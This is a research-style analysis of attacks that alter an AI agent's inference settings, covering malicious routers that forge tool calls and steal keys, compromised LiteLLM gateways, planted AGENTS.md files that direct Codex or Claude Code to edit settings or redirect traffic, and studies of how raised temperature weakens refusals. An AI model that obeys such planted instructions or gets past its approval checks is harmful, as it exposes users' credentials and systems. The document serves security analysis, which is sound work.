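Premise 4 is the weakest. A signature covering the whole request would reveal a changed prompt as well as a changed temperature, and restricting who can edit a configuration file protects every line in it. The only defenses specific to settings are limits on their values, tests across a range of values and alerts for unusual values, all of which Failure-First proposes. These also help against careless developers and hostile callers, so they would fit equally well in an expanded version of CWE-1434.

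### Why not rewrite the tool call?

The main objection to a separate category concerns premise 1. An intermediary that can change the temperature in a request can usually also rewrite the tool call in the response, which gives it far more control.

The objection fits what researchers have observed. Blake Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes a test of 428 routers, in which researchers sent a coding agent's requests through each one and ran every tool call that came back. Nine routers replaced a tool call with a command or software package the attacker had chosen. Without needing to alter anything, 17 free routers read an access key that the researchers had planted in the traffic, and someone then used the key. A test of this kind would probably miss a changed temperature, so it cannot rule out that some routers altered one.

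An intermediary can also rewrite a tool call because the agent cannot reliably check where the call came from. According to Airia, which has built its own gateway, OpenAI does not sign its API responses, and Anthropic signs the model's extended thinking but not its text or tool calls. As long as tool calls are unsigned, an intermediary has little reason to change only the temperature.

This calculation would change if the provider signed every response, because the agent could then detect tool calls forged by an intermediary. The intermediary could still alter the request, and the provider would sign whatever the model wrote in reply. But an intermediary that can alter the temperature can also alter the prompt, so it would probably plant an instruction there instead. Parameter tampering would become the better choice only if something also protected the prompt.

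Anthropic's prefix check gives partial protection of that sort, since it covers the conversation but apparently not effort or the token limit. An intermediary that joined a conversation halfway through could therefore lower the effort without causing an error, but editing an earlier message would cause one. The advantage is small, because an intermediary present from the first request could change the prompt the same way every time, and the check would have no earlier version to compare it with.

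One argument for the category is that some attackers might be able to change inference settings and nothing else. For example, a company might let a junior employee adjust the temperature and token limit on its gateway's control panel, but not the prompts, tools or code. An attacker who stole that employee's password would have the same limited access. Access would also be limited to settings for someone who could edit only a downloaded model's default generation settings file, or for a user who found the temperature in a web application's hidden field.

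An attacker may be able to change only the inference settings, but the access is often wider. The sample file in CWE-1434 lists the model's name beside its temperature, so someone who can edit the file could also switch the agent to a weaker model. Access to an agent's main configuration usually gives an attacker even more control. According to MITRE, that configuration can contain credentials, system prompts and the list of tools. An attacker who can write to it might also turn off the approval step. MITRE gives no example in CWE-1434 or AML.T0081 of an attacker who could change only the inference settings.

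Another possible reply is that a changed temperature in a configuration file remains after the attacker has lost access, whereas an intermediary has to be present to forge each tool call. This gives the attacker an advantage over rewriting traffic, but a planted instruction or a disabled security control in the same file would last just as long. MITRE describes persistence as a feature of configuration changes in general, which supports keeping inference settings within AML.T0081.

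The best reply is that tampering with settings is easier to deny. A command that sends a company's access keys to a stranger is strong evidence of an attack, whereas a temperature of 1.3 might be a mistake, an experiment or a default that changed in an update. MITRE lists only innocent causes for CWE-1434. Mei and colleagues found that companies that host models already choose their own settings without documenting them. A customer who discovered a change would therefore struggle to prove bad intent.

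Deniability is most useful to someone who expects to be identified, such as an employee or a relay that wants to keep its customers. It also suits an attacker who doesn't need to control what the agent does. Lowering the reasoning effort or the token limit wouldn't help a thief who wants access keys, but a relay that charges a fixed price could do it to save money and blame a compatibility problem if a customer complained.

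That gives investigators a reason to record inference settings and treat unexplained changes as possible attacks. MITRE could cover these attacks without a new top-level category. It could name inference settings among the examples in AML.T0081, and use a single technique for requests that an intermediary alters in transit, whether it changes the prompt, the list of tools or the temperature.

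## Where settings can be changed: in transit and through configuration

An inference setting such as temperature is usually stored in a configuration file and sent to the model in a request. An attacker can change it in either place. The attacker must control an intermediary, such as a router or gateway, to change a request in transit. Changing the file requires write access, and later requests built from that file carry the new value.

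Researchers have tested access both in transit and through configuration, mostly to learn whether attackers could steal keys or make an agent run harmful commands. Their work shows who could change the settings but gives little evidence on whether anyone has done so.

### Routers and relays

Developers also use routers to cut costs and to fall back on another model when one fails, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). Most popular agents support routers. Among the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, Luo and colleagues found 25 agents and similar programs that could sensibly use a custom address, and 23 of them let users supply their own key or address.

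A router can change the temperature in some or all requests, and the customer's logs will still show the original value. A typical router sends each request to the provider under one of its own accounts, according to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026). Any record the provider keeps of the value it received is in the router's account, where the customer can't see it.

### The study of 428 routers

For *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) bought access to 28 routers from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. When they tested these routers, nine replaced an agent's tool calls.

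They defined two main attacks. In payload injection, the router puts malicious code into a response, and the agent runs it. In secret exfiltration, the router steals keys or passwords from the traffic. In two variants of injection that are harder to catch, the router tampers with the software packages an agent installs or injects code only under certain conditions.

Of the nine routers that injected malicious code, eight were free (2% of the free routers) and one was paid (3.6% of the paid routers). One paid case is too few to support a comparison of the rates. Two routers used triggers to hide what they were doing. Seventeen touched planted Amazon Web Services credentials, and one took cryptocurrency from a wallet whose private key the researchers had exposed.

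Two further experiments tested whether an apparently honest router could become part of an attack. In one, a leaked OpenAI key was used to generate 100 million GPT-5.4 tokens and more than seven Codex sessions. In the other, the researchers set up decoys with weak security, which handled 2 billion billed tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 sessions, the agent was already in "YOLO mode", acting without asking for approval.

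The decoys are relevant to parameter tampering because the operator of such a service controls every field in the requests that pass through it. If an honest router sends traffic through a compromised service, an operator the router's customers have never heard of can change their settings.

None of the study's four kinds of attack involves an inference setting. The researchers looked for tampering with the tool calls in responses, as *The Cost of Proxies* (2026) explains, so the study doesn't show whether any router changes settings.

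Liu and colleagues also built a malicious router of their own, called Mine, which carried out all four attacks against four public agent frameworks. They used it to evaluate three defenses that a customer can install without the provider's help. Blake Crosley reports the results for the first two:

| Defense | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | Blocks any tool call that the rules do not allow | Blocked every injection, with 1.0% false positives; an attacker who knew about the gate got past it every time |
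| Anomaly screening | Flags unusual responses | Flagged 89.0% of plain injections and about half of the evasive ones |
| Transparency log | Keeps a record that nobody can edit later | Helps an investigation afterwards but blocks nothing |

The gate's perfect score comes from a synthetic benchmark that the researchers wrote themselves. Its failure against an informed attacker is probably a better indication of how it would perform against a determined opponent.

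None of the three defenses would reveal a changed temperature. The gate and the screening inspect responses, and a log on the customer's side would record the temperature the agent sent, not the one the provider received. The gate could still limit the damage, because it would block a forbidden command whether a router forged it or a model wrote it at a high temperature.

### Tampering with responses

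Luo and colleagues assume that a relay can replace any message in either direction as long as the result fits the API's format. This would let the relay change inference settings, since a temperature of 1.7, for example, fits OpenAI's format. Their attack, however, changes only the model's responses.

The relay can edit fields other than commands. It might swap one tool for another, change a tool's arguments, or insert a tool call where the model had refused to make one. It can also change the field that records why the model stopped, which makes the agent repeat a step. If the attack needs information that is not yet available, such as a file path, the relay waits for it to appear in the conversation and uses it in a later edit.

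On APPS, a collection of programming problems, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakness the relay had added. The researchers ran the attack on new-api, an open-source relay with more than 40,000 stars on GitHub, so the result does not depend on unusual software.

Their definition of a successful attack shows how parameter tampering differs. The attack succeeds when

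exec(c′) ≠ exec(c) and view(r′) ≈ view(r)

Here c is the action the model wrote, and c′ is the action the agent receives. The responses r and r′ contain c and c′ respectively, and "view" means everything a developer can inspect afterwards. The agent must do something the model did not write, while the record still looks normal.

When a relay changes the temperature but not the response, c′ equals c. The agent does exactly what the model's output specifies, so the first condition fails even if that output is foolish.

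### What relays do to ordinary requests

Wu and colleagues come closer to testing for changed settings. They assume that a relay can alter generation settings, but they cannot distinguish this from model substitution by comparing answers. They tried to turn off reasoning on the official APIs to isolate its effect, but Claude Opus 5 still returned a thinking block, and the API for GPT-6 Astra rejected the value they used to turn it off.

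Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave noticeably different answers for at least one model, compared with two of the other ten. The difference between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

Some relays' accuracy changed within weeks. One relay matched the official GPT-6 Astra in the first round, with 99.2% of answers correct against the official model's 96.8%. In a second round 11 to 18 days later, it was 24.8 percentage points behind. Another relay went from 24 points behind to about 3. A relay might produce this pattern by lowering the effort only at busy times or by switching between models. In either case, a customer who tests a relay once learns little about how it will handle requests a month later.

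When the same request went to a relay and to the official API, five relays reported a higher input count, by between 4,200 and 60,000 tokens. They may have added text to the prompt or counted tokens differently. The researchers found no confirmed malicious content in 3,332 responses to harmless coding and setup requests, but such requests might not trigger an attack aimed at agents with real tools and credentials.

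### Gateways that companies run themselves

A company can avoid unknown router operators by running its own gateway, but it then has to protect that gateway. Someone with administrator access can change the settings for every application that uses it.

LiteLLM offers two ways to change inference settings. Its configuration can hold a default temperature or token limit for each model, which the gateway adds when a request does not include one. Changing the default temperature does not affect an agent that always sends its own. Administrators can also run custom code on each request before LiteLLM forwards it, and that code can overwrite a value the agent sent.

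Administrator access has been easy to get on many of these gateways. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan by the security company Wiz of about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no authentication. The master key is the administrator's credential, so anyone who tried the default on those gateways could have taken full control. Wiz also found that a logged-in attacker could use a feature meant for custom safety checks to run code on the host machine with the highest privileges.

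Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes a chain of flaws that let an attacker with a low-privilege account become an administrator and then run code on the server. BerriAI, which develops LiteLLM, had fixed the whole chain by the release of 25 April 2026. Crosley counts eleven LiteLLM security advisories in an update of 1 October, including one for a flaw that let any logged-in user make the gateway send out its provider keys.

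A changed default stays in the gateway's configuration until an administrator corrects it. Administrators can see it there, but developers who only send requests through the gateway usually can't.

### Default settings that come with a model

Many open-weight models come with a file called generation_config.json, in which the developer records recommended default settings. The file for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, sets temperature to 0.6 and top-p to 0.9.

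vLLM, a widely used program for serving such models, reads this file by default when it starts. The values apply to any request that does not include its own. If someone raised the temperature in the file to 1.7, an application that omitted the temperature would run at 1.7, while one that sent 0.2 would still get 0.2.

By contrast, vLLM treats a token limit in the file as a ceiling for every request to that server, including requests that ask for more. An attacker who wrote a low limit into the file could therefore cut responses short for all callers.

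The attacker could change the file in the published model or in a copy on the company's own storage. Changing the published model would require the developer's account on the hosting site, but it would affect everyone who downloaded the model afterwards. An attacker without that account could publish a modified copy under a similar name and wait for people to download it. Changing one company's copy requires write access to its storage. Since vLLM reads the file at startup, the new values take effect when the server next restarts and last until someone replaces the file or configures vLLM to ignore it.

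The server's operator can compare the file with the original. vLLM also logs a message when a model's file overrides the normal defaults, but it logs the same message for legitimate files, so the message would not raise suspicion. Callers can't see the file or the log.

### An agent's settings files

Coding agents keep settings on the developer's computer. Codex and Claude Code can both store the reasoning effort in a settings file, alongside the model's name and the agent's permissions. Some of these files apply to the whole computer, while others are stored with a project's code, so a developer who copies the project also gets its settings.

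A stranger who contributes to a project could therefore propose a lower effort level for everyone who works on it. The change would be a single line in the project's history, visible to anyone who reviewed it. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before they work in it, and attacks through its settings files trigger that warning, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic had released three patches against malicious configuration files in the six months before that July report. But the warning applies to the whole folder, and a user who trusts the project will probably accept it without reading every setting.

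Malicious software can bypass the review. NVIDIA describes a demonstration in which a compromised code library detected that it was running inside Codex and wrote a file instructing the agent to add a five-minute delay to programs and leave the change out of its summaries. OpenAI replied that this added little to the risk of using a compromised library. The same is true of tampering with settings, because a library that can write an instruction file can usually write a settings file too, and it can also do far worse damage.

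An attacker can also get the agent to edit its own settings. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (October 2026) reports a real attempt. The company found a malicious AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. Codex reads AGENTS.md, a plain text file of instructions, when it starts work in a folder. A website can save a file to Downloads without a click, and an agent that someone later opens there may follow the file's instructions.

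The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, but a section near the end contained an instruction for Codex to add an entry to its main settings file. That entry then installed a malicious software package. When the researchers tested the file in an isolated environment, Codex installed the package or a harmless substitute in more than 90% of attempts. The settings apply to the whole computer, so the entry would run in every later session, whatever project the user opened.

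The same file holds Codex's reasoning effort setting. *Forever* did not test whether a planted instruction could lower it, but a request to change the effort level would look more innocent than a request to install a package.

The researchers wrote a similar file for Claude Code, with instructions to save a small settings change that would send its requests to a server the attacker controlled. The file described this server as the company's internal gateway. Claude Code saved the change about half the time, as Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*. It normally asks a person to approve such a change, and it often refuses ones that look wrong.

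Each redirected request carries the user's login token, which the researchers set out to steal. An attacker who received the requests could also change the effort setting or the token limit before forwarding the requests to Anthropic. One edit to a settings file would then give the attacker the same position as a malicious router, even though the developer never chose to use a router.

Forever blocked the installation before any code ran and could not determine how the file had reached the customer's computer. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, could not independently check Forever's estimate that about half of its customers run an agent in Downloads. David notes that BleepingComputer, a security news site, confirmed part of the route. The site's test file landed in Downloads without a prompt in Chrome, Edge and Firefox, though the browsers showed a notification. Brave asked for approval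 first.

### Settings inside agent skills

A skill is a folder of instructions, and sometimes scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. It begins with a short block of metadata that states its name and when to use it. In Claude Code, the metadata can also set the model and effort level used while the skill is active.

Suppose a company's developers review code with a popular skill that runs at high effort. An attacker takes over the skill author's account and publishes an update that changes only the effort level from high to low. This would be parameter tampering because the skill's instructions are unchanged.

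The effect lasts only while the skill is in use, but returns each time the agent loads it. A developer can read the metadata and would see the edit immediately by comparing the two versions. Google Cloud warns that such add-ons inherit the agent's trust, so a hijacked publisher account or update can introduce an attacker's logic through what looks like a standard tool.

There are no published cases of a skill altered in this way. An attacker who can edit a skill's metadata can also edit the instructions below it, so changing only the effort setting would mainly make sense if the attacker expected the company to scan the skill's instructions and scripts but not its metadata.

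### Applications that pass on their users' values

Many web applications build a model request from what the user's browser sends. If the server copies every field it receives into that request, a user can set the temperature, token limit or effort level even when the page has no controls for them.

The attacker needs only an ordinary account, or no account if the application is open to the public. The change normally lasts for one request and affects the attacker's own session. The most likely victim is the company that pays for the model, because a user who raises the token limit and the effort setting on thousands of requests can run up a large bill. The company can see the changed values if it logs its outgoing requests.

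A changed setting can affect other people if the application saves it. For example, an application might store one temperature for a whole team and fail to check who is allowed to edit it. A junior member could then change the temperature for every colleague, and it would stay that way until someone noticed. A link with a temperature in its web address would similarly affect anyone who clicked it.

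### How the routes compare

| Route | Access the attacker needs | How long the change lasts | Who could see it | What else the attacker could usually do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router or relay | Control of the service | As long as the operator keeps making it | The operator; perhaps the provider | Read and rewrite all traffic |
| Company gateway | An account that can edit model settings | Until someone corrects the configuration | The gateway's administrators | Depends on the account; an administrator can steal keys and redirect traffic |
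| Model's default file | Write access to the published model or a local copy | From the next restart until someone replaces the file | The server's operator | Often alter other files in the same folder |
| Agent's settings file | Write access, or an agent that obeys planted text | Until someone edits the file | The developer | Change permissions or redirect traffic |
| Skill metadata | Control of the skill or its updates | While the skill is active, each time it loads | Anyone who reads the skill | Change the skill's instructions and scripts |
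| Application that forwards user values | An ordinary user account | One request, unless the application saves it | The application's owner | Little beyond what the user could already do |

The routes that affect the most people also tend to give the attacker the most power. A router operator could change the temperature for thousands of customers but could also forge their tool calls, so the objection that attackers have stronger options fully applies to the operator. A user who finds an unprotected temperature field may have no stronger option, but can rarely harm anyone except the application's owner.

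The most likely exceptions are an employee with limited rights on a company gateway and an outsider who can change a shared setting in an application. Both can affect other people's requests but cannot rewrite them. They don't need any of the advanced techniques in the router studies, and a company can stop both by tightening its permissions.

### The record of incidents

No known public report describes an attacker changing an inference setting in someone else's requests. Attackers have repeatedly gained access to places where they could have done so, but the published accounts describe other goals.

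In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main repository for Python software. Trend Micro found that the malicious code searched infected machines for more than 50 kinds of secrets, including cloud credentials, and installed a permanent back door. Code running inside a gateway such as LiteLLM can alter any request that passes through it, but this code was built to steal credentials and spread to other machines.

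It happened again on 21 October, when LiteLLM's own release system published a compromised version 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that had been in a public code repository since May. The key led to three stolen GitHub tokens, which led to the compromised release.

Attackers also target gateways directly. Wiz set up decoy servers and recorded credential theft, cryptocurrency mining, remote commands and prompt injection, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026). Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* describes attempts to abuse a button that tests whether a model is set up correctly. The test accepts an address to contact, and the attackers supplied their own, hoping the gateway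 would send its provider key there. This attack changes the address in a request rather than an inference setting.

Two findings come closest to an observed case of parameter tampering. In Wu and colleagues' test, four relays returned forbidden tool calls, and in Mei and colleagues' test, some hosts did not seem to apply the temperature they received. Neither finding establishes that anyone changed a setting on purpose.

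The lack of known cases is moderate evidence that parameter tampering is rare. A thief can sell or use a stolen key immediately, but earns nothing by changing the temperature. The evidence is weaker for relays lowering effort settings or token limits, because this saves them money and neither of the two large relay tests could have isolated such a change.

Investigators could also miss a changed setting after an ordinary break-in. The usual response to a compromised gateway is to remove the malicious code and replace the stolen keys. But LiteLLM can keep its model settings in a database that reinstalling the software does not reset, so a default changed by an intruder could remain in use after the cleanup.

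## What changed settings do to refusals

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. Changing the temperature leaves that training in place, but it changes how often the software picks lower-scoring tokens, and some of those tokens begin an answer instead of a refusal. Most researchers who have tested this effect changed the temperature in their own requests to open-weight models. A temperature of 1.7 has the same effect whoever sets it, so their results also apply when an attacker changes the setting in someone else's request.

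### How a higher temperature could weaken a refusal

Failure-First (also written F41LUR3-F1R57) proposes a mechanism. When a model begins responding to a harmful request, tokens that start a refusal usually score higher than tokens that start an answer. A higher temperature narrows the gap, so the model starts an answer more often.

The size of the effect depends on how wide the gap was. Suppose a response can open in only two ways, one that refuses and one that complies. The chance of complying is then:

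| Gap between the scores | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing leads by 10 | 0% | 0.005% | 0.28% |
| Refusing leads by 3 | 0% | 4.7% | 14.6% |
| Refusing leads by 1 | 0% | 26.9% | 35.7% |
| Complying leads by 3 | 100% | 95.3% | 85.4% |

If refusal starts out much more likely than compliance, the model still refuses almost every time at a temperature of 1.7, although its chance of complying has grown about sixtyfold. The absolute change is largest when the two probabilities start out closer, so borderline requests should be the most sensitive to temperature. If compliance starts out more likely, a higher temperature makes the model refuse more often, because it moves the odds toward even.

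Top-p can protect the firmest refusals. With top-p at 0.99 and temperature applied first, the software discards the complying option whenever refusing has at least 99% of the probability. That requires a logit gap between refusing and complying of about 4.6 at a temperature of 1, and about 7.8 at 1.7. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.7 therefore removes this protection for requests with gaps between those values.

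Real refusals depend on more than one token. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, began 87 of its 91 refusals at temperature 0 with "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2, 43% of its responses to the refused prompts diverged from that opening within four tokens. About half of those were still refusals, worded differently, and the rest no longer matched a known refusal.

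Internal activity associated with refusing also became less frequent over the first few tokens, while comparable activity unrelated to refusing did not change. An odd early word may therefore make the model less likely to refuse in the words that follow. But a response that departs from the usual opening does not necessarily give a harmful answer, and at a temperature of 2 much of the text may be useless.

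### Why very high temperatures produce gibberish

One unlikely token can derail a refusal, but a useful harmful answer needs hundreds of sensible tokens in a row. High temperatures make poor tokens far more common. If each token had just a 1% chance of being nonsense, a 300-token answer would be free of nonsense only about 5% of the time. Errors also build up, because the model continues from the tokens already picked.

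An attacker therefore needs a temperature high enough to disturb the refusal and low enough to leave a readable answer. Some models may have no such temperature. Nemotron 3 Nano, a 30-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, produced only gibberish at 1.7 in Failure-First's tests, and no attack on it succeeded. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested what seems to be the same model at lower temperatures. The model gave harmful answers to 53.3% of harmful requests at a temperature of 0 and 53.9% at 1.

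Models fail at harmless tasks in the same way. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to produce random numbers. At temperatures from 2.5 to 10, they often failed to use the requested format and gave enormous numbers more frequently.

### One changed draw and the worst of many

The best-known result is from *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang et al., 2023), the research behind Promptfoo's database entry. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reports that Huang and colleagues raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to more than 95% across 11 open models by changing only the generation settings.

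That figure is based on the worst of many responses to each request, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. For each request, Huang's team used 49 combinations of temperature, top-p and top-k, with temperatures up to 1, and collected eight responses with each combination. A scoring model picked the worst of the 392 responses, and a second model judged whether that one was harmful. The figure therefore does not mean that a changed temperature makes a model answer 95% of harmful requests.

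On Llama 2 13B Chat, this method succeeded for 89% of requests. The team compared it with an attack that adds specially optimized text to the prompt, which succeeded for 31%, but that attack got only one response per request. With 392 tries, even rare failures become near certainties. If a model has a probability p of answering a harmful request, the probability of at least one harmful answer in K tries is

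1 − (1 − p)^K

At p = 1% and K = 392, the result is 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of the number of tries. They sent 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models, collected 49 responses to each prompt under each combination of settings, and added temperatures of 1.5 and 2. On the 13B model, the share of responses that were harmful stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one harmful response in 49 rose steadily with temperature, top-p and top-k.

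Both results can be true because a higher temperature spreads the risk over more prompts. Suppose a model always answers 20 of 100 harmful prompts and never answers the other 80. The attacker's average success rate is 20%, however many times they try each prompt. Suppose a higher temperature lowers the rate to 80% for those 20 prompts and raises it to 5% for the other 80. The average success rate for one response is still 20%, but an attacker with 49 tries at each prompt would succeed on about 93 of them.

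The researchers found that many prompts became less likely to succeed at higher temperatures, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. They conclude that the gain came from combining random settings with many tries. The exception was the smaller 7B model, whose success rate for a single response rose more clearly with temperature.

The researchers also tried 160 prompts from another benchmark on the 7B model, with 50 responses each at a temperature of 2. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts, close to the 88% reported for the best specialized attack on that benchmark, although the two figures come from different judges. The 83% figure overstates how often the model did something dangerous, because some of those prompts were barely harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

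An attacker who changes a customer's temperature setting normally affects a single response, because the customer sends each request once and the attacker can't choose the worst of 392 responses. Most customers also don't ask for anything harmful. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* reports that for prompts that models answered harmlessly at a temperature of 0, only 0.72% to 1.40% of responses were harmful at a temperature of 2.

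A public chatbot is more exposed, because some of its users make harmful requests. If it received 10,000 of them in a month, a three-percentage-point rise in the success rate would mean 300 more harmful answers. An agent that retries after each refusal would also sample many responses to the same request instead of one.

An attacker could raise a chatbot's temperature and then, as an ordinary user, send it the same harmful request hundreds of times. But anyone who can run an open-weight model can do the same with that model on their own computer, without breaking into anything. Tampering would help only if the attacker wanted information that the chatbot's model could provide and open models couldn't, or wanted to embarrass the chatbot's owner.

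### Why the success rate can also fall

Chan, Chan and Poh, in *Can LLMs Have a Fever?*, found that a higher temperature made some models more vulnerable and others less. Two of the three were school students in Singapore, and the third was their mentor at DSO National Laboratories, a defense research organization. They combined 40 forbidden questions with 24 jailbreak prompts, sent each combination three times, and repeated this at five temperatures from 0 to 1. Averaged over their four categories of harm, the success rates were:

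| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 22.9% | 25.9% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 30.2% | 33.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 83.2% | 81.1% |
| Vicuna 33B | 86.5% | 83.5% |

These results suggest that raising the temperature tends to reduce refusals in a model that usually refuses and harmful answers in one that usually complies. This is consistent with higher temperatures narrowing the gaps between token probabilities. At a temperature of 0, a model gave the same kind of response all three times, but at higher temperatures one or two of the three sometimes differed.

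But the changes are only two to three points, which is small for what the abstract calls "a strong correlation". The grading was also loose. A response counted as a success if it contained profanity or showed willingness to help. ChatGPT graded most of the responses and was right 91.5% of the time in a sample check. Without a jailbreak prompt, ChatGPT refused every question at every temperature, as expected of a model with a wide gap.

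Dimino and colleagues found that raising the temperature does not always lower an attack success rate that is already high. They sent 989 prompts about financial crime to nine open models, with a system prompt that cast the model as a former trader who explains such schemes. When the temperature went from 0 to 1, the success rate rose for eight of the nine models, with changes across all nine ranging from −2.5 to +3.4 percentage points. For Olmo 3 32B Think, it rose from 91.7% to 94.2%.

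Narrowing gaps can still explain that rise, because each request has its own gap. If a model complies firmly with nine requests in ten and only just refuses the tenth, a higher temperature barely affects the nine but sometimes makes the model answer the tenth. The average rate at a temperature of 0 is therefore a poor predictor of whether that rate will rise or fall at higher temperatures.

Dimino and colleagues call one model "markedly temperature-fragile" because its rate rose from 87.4% to 90.1%. In the same study, follow-up questions raised the rate far more. With the temperature fixed at 0, Nemotron 3 Nano's rate rose from 53.3% after one question to 95.9% by the fifth round, as an attacking model adapted its requests.

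### The ten-scenario pilot

Failure-First reports a much larger effect. Its pilot ran ten scenarios on Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, first at a temperature of 1 and then at 1.7 with top-p at 0.99. The attack succeeded in two scenarios at the lower temperature and five at the higher one.

Chance could easily explain that difference. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.35, so if temperature had no effect, about a third of such experiments would still show a gap at least this large. The test treats the two sets of runs as unrelated, although they used the same scenarios. Comparing each scenario's results at the two temperatures doesn't strengthen the evidence. Four refusals became successes and at least one success was lost. With five changes, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as four to one, in either direction, 37.5% of the time. The pilot would have needed about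 40 scenarios at each temperature to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 20% to 50%.

The pilot also lacked repeated runs at a temperature of 1, which would have shown how much the results vary when the settings stay the same. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent harmful prompts to Llama 3.1 8B five times each at that temperature. For 23.6% of the prompts, the five responses did not all get the same verdict. Some of the pilot's four new successes might therefore have appeared in a second run at the original setting.

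F41LUR3-F1R57 graded the responses by heuristics, which usually means simple rules such as searching for refusal phrases. Such rules can mistake an unusually worded refusal for an answer, and unusual wording becomes more common as the temperature rises. They can also count garbled text as a success. Even the trained judge that Huang's team used made this mistake with some responses that contained only placeholder or end-of-text markers, which the team had to filter out. F41LUR3-F1R57 reports that its responses stayed fluent, which makes garbling less likely but doesn't rule out misread refusals.

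The pilot gives no top-p value for the runs at a temperature of 1, so it may have changed two settings at once. If the default top-p was lower than 0.99, some of the effect could have come from the change in top-p.

In tests on two other models, the success rate rose by 13.9 points on Qwen3.5 397B, while the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano produced gibberish. Failure-First suggests that mid-sized models are the most vulnerable, but three models from two families are too few to separate the effect of size from that of training.

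Failure-First is wrong to call the pilot the first test of its kind, because Huang and colleagues varied temperature and top-p in 2023. Chan and colleagues also claim to be the first to study temperature and jailbreaking, which suggests that researchers in this area often miss one another's work.

### What larger tests found

In *Strong but Brittle*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) attacked gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight reasoning models, with prompts designed to bypass or take over the model's reasoning about whether to refuse. They varied the temperature from 0 to 1.6 and found only marginal differences.

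That result does not contradict the pilot, because most of these attacks already worked. At a temperature of 0, two of the attacks succeeded about 86% and 91% of the time against the smaller gpt-oss model on one set of 313 harmful requests, so their success rates had little room to rise. The attack with the 86% rate became slightly less effective as the temperature went up, much as attacks on Vicuna and Mistral did in the Singapore study. Chen and colleagues did not vary the temperature for plain harmful requests, which gpt-oss almost always refused.

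Larsen did test plain requests, on a much larger scale than the pilot. He gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, and collected 70,080 responses. Higher temperatures made the models less consistent. On Gemma 3 12B, for example, the share of prompts whose verdict changed at least once rose from 4.9% at a temperature of 0 to 12.6% at 1.

Yet the models fully complied least often at a temperature of 1, in 3.0% of responses. Larsen suggests that the responses may have become less coherent rather than safer. Either way, less consistent refusals did not lead to more harmful answers on average.

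The stability of verdicts varied widely with the type of request, as expected if borderline requests have narrow gaps. Verdicts were unstable for 89.3% of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material and for none of the 15 about self-harm. Prompts with obviously harmful words such as "bomb" also tended to get more consistent refusals.

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four jailbreak methods on five open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed the success rate by up to 18 percentage points, but in no consistent direction. The evaluation used only ten prompts, so one changed result shifted the rate by ten points. When they varied the temperature while creating the attacks, the success rate rose mildly for the 70-billion-parameter model and showed no clear trend for the smaller models.

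Editing the prompt can have a much larger effect than any of these temperature changes. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the temperature at 0 and gave Llama 2 7B an ordinary system prompt describing a personality. The success rate of one existing attack rose from 2% to 58%. An intermediary that wanted to weaken refusals would probably do better by adding a few innocent-looking words than by raising the temperature, although a content filter could at least inspect the words.

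Most of this research covers temperatures between 0 and 1, and many customers already use settings well above 0. Ollama's default is 0.8, according to *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026). If a customer uses that default, an attacker would have to raise the temperature above 1 to make much difference, where there is less evidence and gibberish becomes more likely.

### Models of 2026

Few published tests vary the temperature on models released in 2026. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* measures how well refusals in recent open models, such as Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, survive edits meant to remove them. All its measurements use a temperature of 0, and it warns that this may overstate how often the models refuse at other settings.

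Chen and colleagues also tried two of their attacks on GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Opus 4.8, but only at a requested temperature of 0. No published test seems to compare several temperatures on a closed frontier model of 2026, and many of those models no longer accept the setting.

Reasoning effort is still adjustable on most of them, so its effect on refusals matters more now. Chen and colleagues ran their attacks on gpt-oss at low, medium and high effort. Two of the attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time at every level, so extra reasoning didn't protect the model against them. Gpt-oss reasons about safety rules before it answers, so lowering the effort might make it miss a plain harmful request that it would otherwise refuse, but they didn't test requests without an attack.

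### Safety checks that are themselves models

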